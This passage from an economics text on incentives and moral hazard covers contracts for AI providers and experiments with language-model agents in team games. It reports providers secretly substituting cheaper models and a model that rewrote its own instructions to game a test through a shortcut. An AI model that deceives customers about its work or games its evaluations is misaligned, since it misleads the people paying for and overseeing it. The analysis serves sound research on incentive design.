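Winter's theory predicts that unequal pay can help identical agents coordinate when each one's effort adds more if the others work. Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2010) tested this in *Treating Equals Unequally* with teams of three people, who each decided whether to make a costly effort. They varied whether the members received equal or unequal rewards, and whether their efforts were complements or substitutes.

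In a short experiment with strangers, unequal rewards could raise output by making coordination easier, and the effect depended strongly on how efforts combined. Equal treatment was neither necessary nor sufficient for high effort. These results support the theory's claim that the best pay scheme depends on the technology. But colleagues who work together for years may resent a pay gap more than strangers do.

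### Do riskier jobs have weaker incentives?

With a risk-averse agent, the model predicts weaker incentives where luck matters more. Suppose output is effort plus normally distributed luck with variance σ², an effort of a costs a²/2, and the agent has the exponential utility introduced earlier, with risk aversion ρ. Under a share α he chooses an effort of α. The total gain, after a deduction for his risk, is

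α − α²/2 − ½ρα²σ²,

which is largest at α = 1/(1 + ρσ²). If ρσ² rises from 0.25 to 1, the best share falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-off between Risk and Incentives*, reviewed studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchisees and found little evidence that incentives are weaker where risk is higher. Where the two were related, they more often rose together. He suggested that in predictable jobs employers know what should be done, so they can assign tasks and check that workers do them, but in uncertain jobs they leave the decisions to workers and pay them by results.

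People also choose their jobs. If the least risk-averse people take the riskiest work, employers may be able to give them strong incentives without paying them much extra to bear the risk. Ackerberg and Botticini (2002) found evidence of such matching between landlords and tenants in Renaissance Tuscany. Once they controlled for the matching, risk sharing seemed to affect contracts. So the evidence counts against the simple prediction that riskier jobs have flatter pay, but it does not show that people are indifferent to risk.

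### What does an AI provider hide?

A customer who buys text or code from an AI provider sees the response, but not which model wrote it or how much computation the provider used. Those two choices are the hidden action. Providers commonly charge by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. A provider that has promised its best model at a fixed price per token can raise its profit by secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model. It may also profit from making responses needlessly long.

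Models give varying answers to the same request, so one poor response is weak evidence that a provider substituted a different model. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) cites an audit study which concluded that customers can hardly detect a substitution from responses alone, and which suggested hardware that verifies which model ran. If such hardware became standard, customers could pay a flat price for the model they ordered. Until then, they can make payment depend on quality.

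### Giving the provider a share

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a customer who pays a provider a share α of the value of its answers. The provider privately chooses a large language model (LLM) and a number of tokens x. Accuracy rises with x, but by less and less, towards a ceiling M:

accuracy = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where k measures how fast it rises. If a token costs the provider c, it adds tokens until the last one earns only what it costs, so that αMke^(−kx) = c. The resulting accuracy is M(1 − τ/α), where τ = c/(Mk) is the lowest share at which the model is worth running. If only one model existed, the customer would do best to offer a share of √τ.

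A provider with two models may switch from the cheaper to the better one when its share passes a threshold. Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curves to real models, adding the number of tokens each model uses before it answers anything correctly. The formulas give these results for two small Llama models on mathematics problems, when the larger model's price per token is four times the smaller's. The last column is in percentage points of accuracy.

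| Contract | Model the provider uses | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 0.14 | Smaller | 509 | 43% | 37.2 |
| Share of 0.37 | Larger | 592 | 70% | 44.6 |
| Share of 0.23, if she could insist on the larger model | Larger | 490 | 63% | 49.0 |

The customer's best contract gives the provider a share of 0.37, just enough to make it switch. She loses 4.4 points because she can't see the model, on top of what she loses by not controlling the computation. She can work this out from average accuracy alone because the contract is linear and both sides are risk neutral.

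Payment from a customer does not always get the provider to switch to the stronger model. In one pairing, the stronger model used so many tokens before producing correct answers that the provider would never choose it, even if paid the full value of the work.

To test the model, Sreenivas and Larson let a simple learning program choose the language model and the token budget over 2,000 rounds. It learned to switch at a share of 0.41 for the Llama pair, and its thresholds for other pairs were usually within 10–15% of the predictions. Because the program's only goal was to maximise its payoff, the test shows that a provider could find the predicted response by trial and error, but not whether real providers would want to.

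### A contract as a statistical test

The customer may not know the provider's costs. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) designed contracts for a customer who knows only an upper limit on how much more the best model costs than the cheapest.

Suppose she pays a bonus whenever a response passes a test, which happens with probability q₁ under the better model and q₀ under the cheaper one. If the better model costs c more, the smallest bonus that works is c/(q₁ − q₀), as in the earlier example with one agent. Her expected payment is therefore

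q₁ · c/(q₁ − q₀) = c/(1 − q₀/q₁).

Statisticians call q₀ the test's false positive rate and q₁ its true positive rate, so the cheapest contract uses the test with the smallest q₀/q₁. Saig and colleagues proved that this holds with any number of cheaper models if the customer uses the largest q₀/q₁ among them and sets c at her upper limit.

Researchers computed contracts for three sizes of the Llama 2 family, which are now several generations old. The easier of two sets of programming problems needed higher payments, because the largest model's success rate on it was closer to those of the smaller models. Setting contracts without knowing the costs raised the expected payment by about 15%, both for programming and for conversations that another model graded from 1 to 10.

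For conversations, the contract with the lowest expected payment paid only for the highest scores, which could deter a risk-averse provider. A contract that instead kept the largest possible payment low had three payment levels: nothing for the worst responses, a standard price for most, and extra for the best.

### Customers who can leave at any time

These contracts cover a fixed amount of work, but many customers can cancel at any time. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* that the option to cancel can stop ordinary performance pay from working.

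One of their examples uses results from a software benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, while Opus cost 3.36 times as much. Suppose the customer pays for each success and leaves after the first. The provider then receives one payment whichever model it uses. If an attempt with Sonnet costs 1, reaching a success costs 1/0.5 = 2 on average with Sonnet and 3.36/0.61 = 5.5 with Opus. No price per success, however high, makes Opus worth using. (The customer may not mind much, since Sonnet needs 2 attempts on average and Opus 1.6. The failure matters if a wrong attempt does harm.)

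Paying only for an unbroken run of successes is the cheapest contract for a fixed number of tasks. But a customer who leaves after the first failure would never pay, so the provider would again use the cheaper model.

Velasevic and colleagues found the contract with the smallest maximum payment that works however the customer decides to leave. It pays a fixed prize if the record when the customer leaves is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one, and nothing otherwise. For these two models, the provider earns the prize if at least 55.6% of the tasks so far have succeeded.

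If the customer leaves after the first failure, the provider earns the prize by succeeding at least twice beforehand, which happens 37% of the time with Opus and 25% with Sonnet. Opus costs the provider 6.6 more and raises its chance of earning the prize by 12 percentage points, so the prize must be at least 54 to make Opus worth using. With a prize of 54, the provider expects to receive about 20 for work that costs it 8.6.

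An honest provider can also lose the prize through bad luck. A more lenient test reduces that risk but requires a larger prize. The customer must know how often each model succeeds, or rely on a rougher test against a promised success rate. She also needs enough bargaining power to impose such terms.

### Language models in a team

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a text game based on Holmström's team model. Two language models each have a case with several options, one of which is unsafe. Each model can make a query to find out which option is unsafe in the other's case, but not in its own. At the start, each chooses between making this query, which lowers its reward by 0.10, and answering an easy question about its own case, which adds 0.35. A model that made a query can post a warning. Each model then picks an option for its own case and receives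 0.15 if it picks the best safe one. If both pick correctly, each receives another 0.50.

If a model picks correctly only after a warning, each model earns 0.55 when both make queries and 0.35 when neither does. If only one makes a query, it earns −0.10 and its partner earns 0.50. Both making queries and neither making one are equilibria, as in the complements project. A model gains from making a query only if it is more than 90% sure that its partner will too.

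Malenfant tested fourteen open-weight models and four closed ones. The table gives results for the four closed models and one open-weight model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra, at a query cost of 0.10. Queries measure effort, useful warnings measure communication, and joint success measures output.

| Model | Made a query | Useful information reached partner | Both chose correctly | Answers in the required format |
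|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 89% | 78% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 51% | 22% | 44% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44% | 44% | 20% | 69% |
| Fable 5 | 27% | 2% | 0% | 49% |

The last column matters because a low success rate doesn't always mean shirking. Some models often failed to give a valid answer. Others made an effort but achieved little. For example, the small Gemma-2-2B made queries 78% of the time but passed on useful information only 9% of the time. The best of the other public models succeeded in 27% of games, averaged over several versions of the game.

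Raising the cost of a query reduced effort, as the theory predicts. Sol queried 99% of the time at a cost of 0.15 and 4% of the time at 0.40. Opus queried 100% of the time at no cost and 13% of the time at 0.40. Muse's rate also fell, but mostly because it gave fewer valid answers.

The models differed more in larger groups. Each agent's reward for team success stayed at 0.50, but success now required every agent to make a query. With ten agents, each must be almost 99% sure that any given teammate will make a query for its own query to be worthwhile. Opus's query rate fell to 15%, while Sol's was still 96%. The theory allows either result, because it is an equilibrium for every agent to make a query and also for none to.

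In a separate test, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always made its query and posted its warning. He stated the model's payoff from each action in the prompt and varied the model's share of the team reward. Sol and Nemotron never made a query when it would have lowered their own payoff, in 1,395 decisions each. Opus made the query in 46% of such cases, Muse in 70% and Fable in 98%.

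The models had almost always compared the payoffs correctly. In its written explanations, Fable typically acknowledged the loss and gave the partner's safety as its reason for accepting it. These explanations may not reveal the real cause, and a game with less talk of safety might have produced more selfish choices. Fable's low query rate in the full game also shows that Malenfant could not have predicted its behaviour there from the scripted test.

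### Does a language model respond to payment?

In the scripted test, some models followed stated payoffs closely and others overrode them. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested a different kind of incentive and found that mentioning incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success in 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks. Allowing more computation raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost, but extra computation could help even an agent that doesn't respond to rewards.

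Su argues that a reward is an incentive only if it enters the agent's decision. In Malenfant's game, the model had to choose between two actions with stated payoffs. But promising a bonus to a model that already does a task as well as it can may not change what it does.

Even a language model told to maximise profit may do it badly. Sreenivas and Larson asked three language models to make the provider's decisions. All three chose the better model more often as their share rose, but they spent too few tokens.

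The costs these models faced were only numbers in a prompt. But the company that runs a model pays for the computation, and if the company keeps what it saves, it has the motive that the theory assumes. This is the strongest case for using contract theory here. Dütting and colleagues add that AI agents increasingly act for different users and are too opaque to supervise directly.

A customer can also learn what effort achieves more easily than most employers, who must first find out who really worked. She can run a public model herself, with any number of tokens, and measure the results. She can't do this with a provider's private models, so for those she must rely on published tests that may not resemble her own work.

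### Do copies of one model choose independently?

It is doubtful that each agent takes the others' choices as fixed when the agents are copies of one model and read similar prompts, as in Malenfant's teams. If two copies always chose alike, each would get 0.65 minus the cost of a query if both made queries and 0.35 if neither did, so both would make queries at any cost below 0.30. If each took the other's choice as fixed, both making queries would no longer be an equilibrium once the cost rose above 0.15.

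At costs from 0.20 to 0.30, Sol still queried 70–80% of the time and Opus about half the time. That is closer to what agents who choose alike would do. But the models may also have been trying to maximise the team's score, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The copies' mistakes, at least, looked independent. In groups of ten, each Sol agent chose correctly 96% of the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would be correct in 66.5% of games, and they were all correct in 69%. A principal who hires many copies should therefore assume neither that they act as one nor that they act separately.

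### Can the customer verify the reward?

Programs can check a mathematical answer or run tests on code, but a summary of medical notes has no answer key. If another model grades the summary, the contract pays for whatever that model scores highly. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* also points out that noisy grading can discourage a provider from paying for an expensive model, because the result may still get a low score. According to Sreenivas and Larson, a fixed cost of checking doesn't change the best share, but a customer should offer no contract if that cost exceeds what she would keep.

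An agent may also reach a correct outcome without the intended effort. When Malenfant let Muse rewrite its own instructions after seeing its scores, Muse's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the option with the highest stated value was always unsafe, and Muse had learned to choose the next highest.

This shortcut gave the right answers without queries as long as the pattern held. When Malenfant made the unsafe option unrelated to the stated values, the success rate fell to 12.5%, and when he made the lowest-valued option unsafe, it fell to zero. He then rewarded queries only if they improved the result in each of several games that looked identical but had different unsafe options. Muse's new instructions led it to query every time and succeed in all three versions. A principal can use this method only if she can rerun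 the same task with the hidden facts changed.
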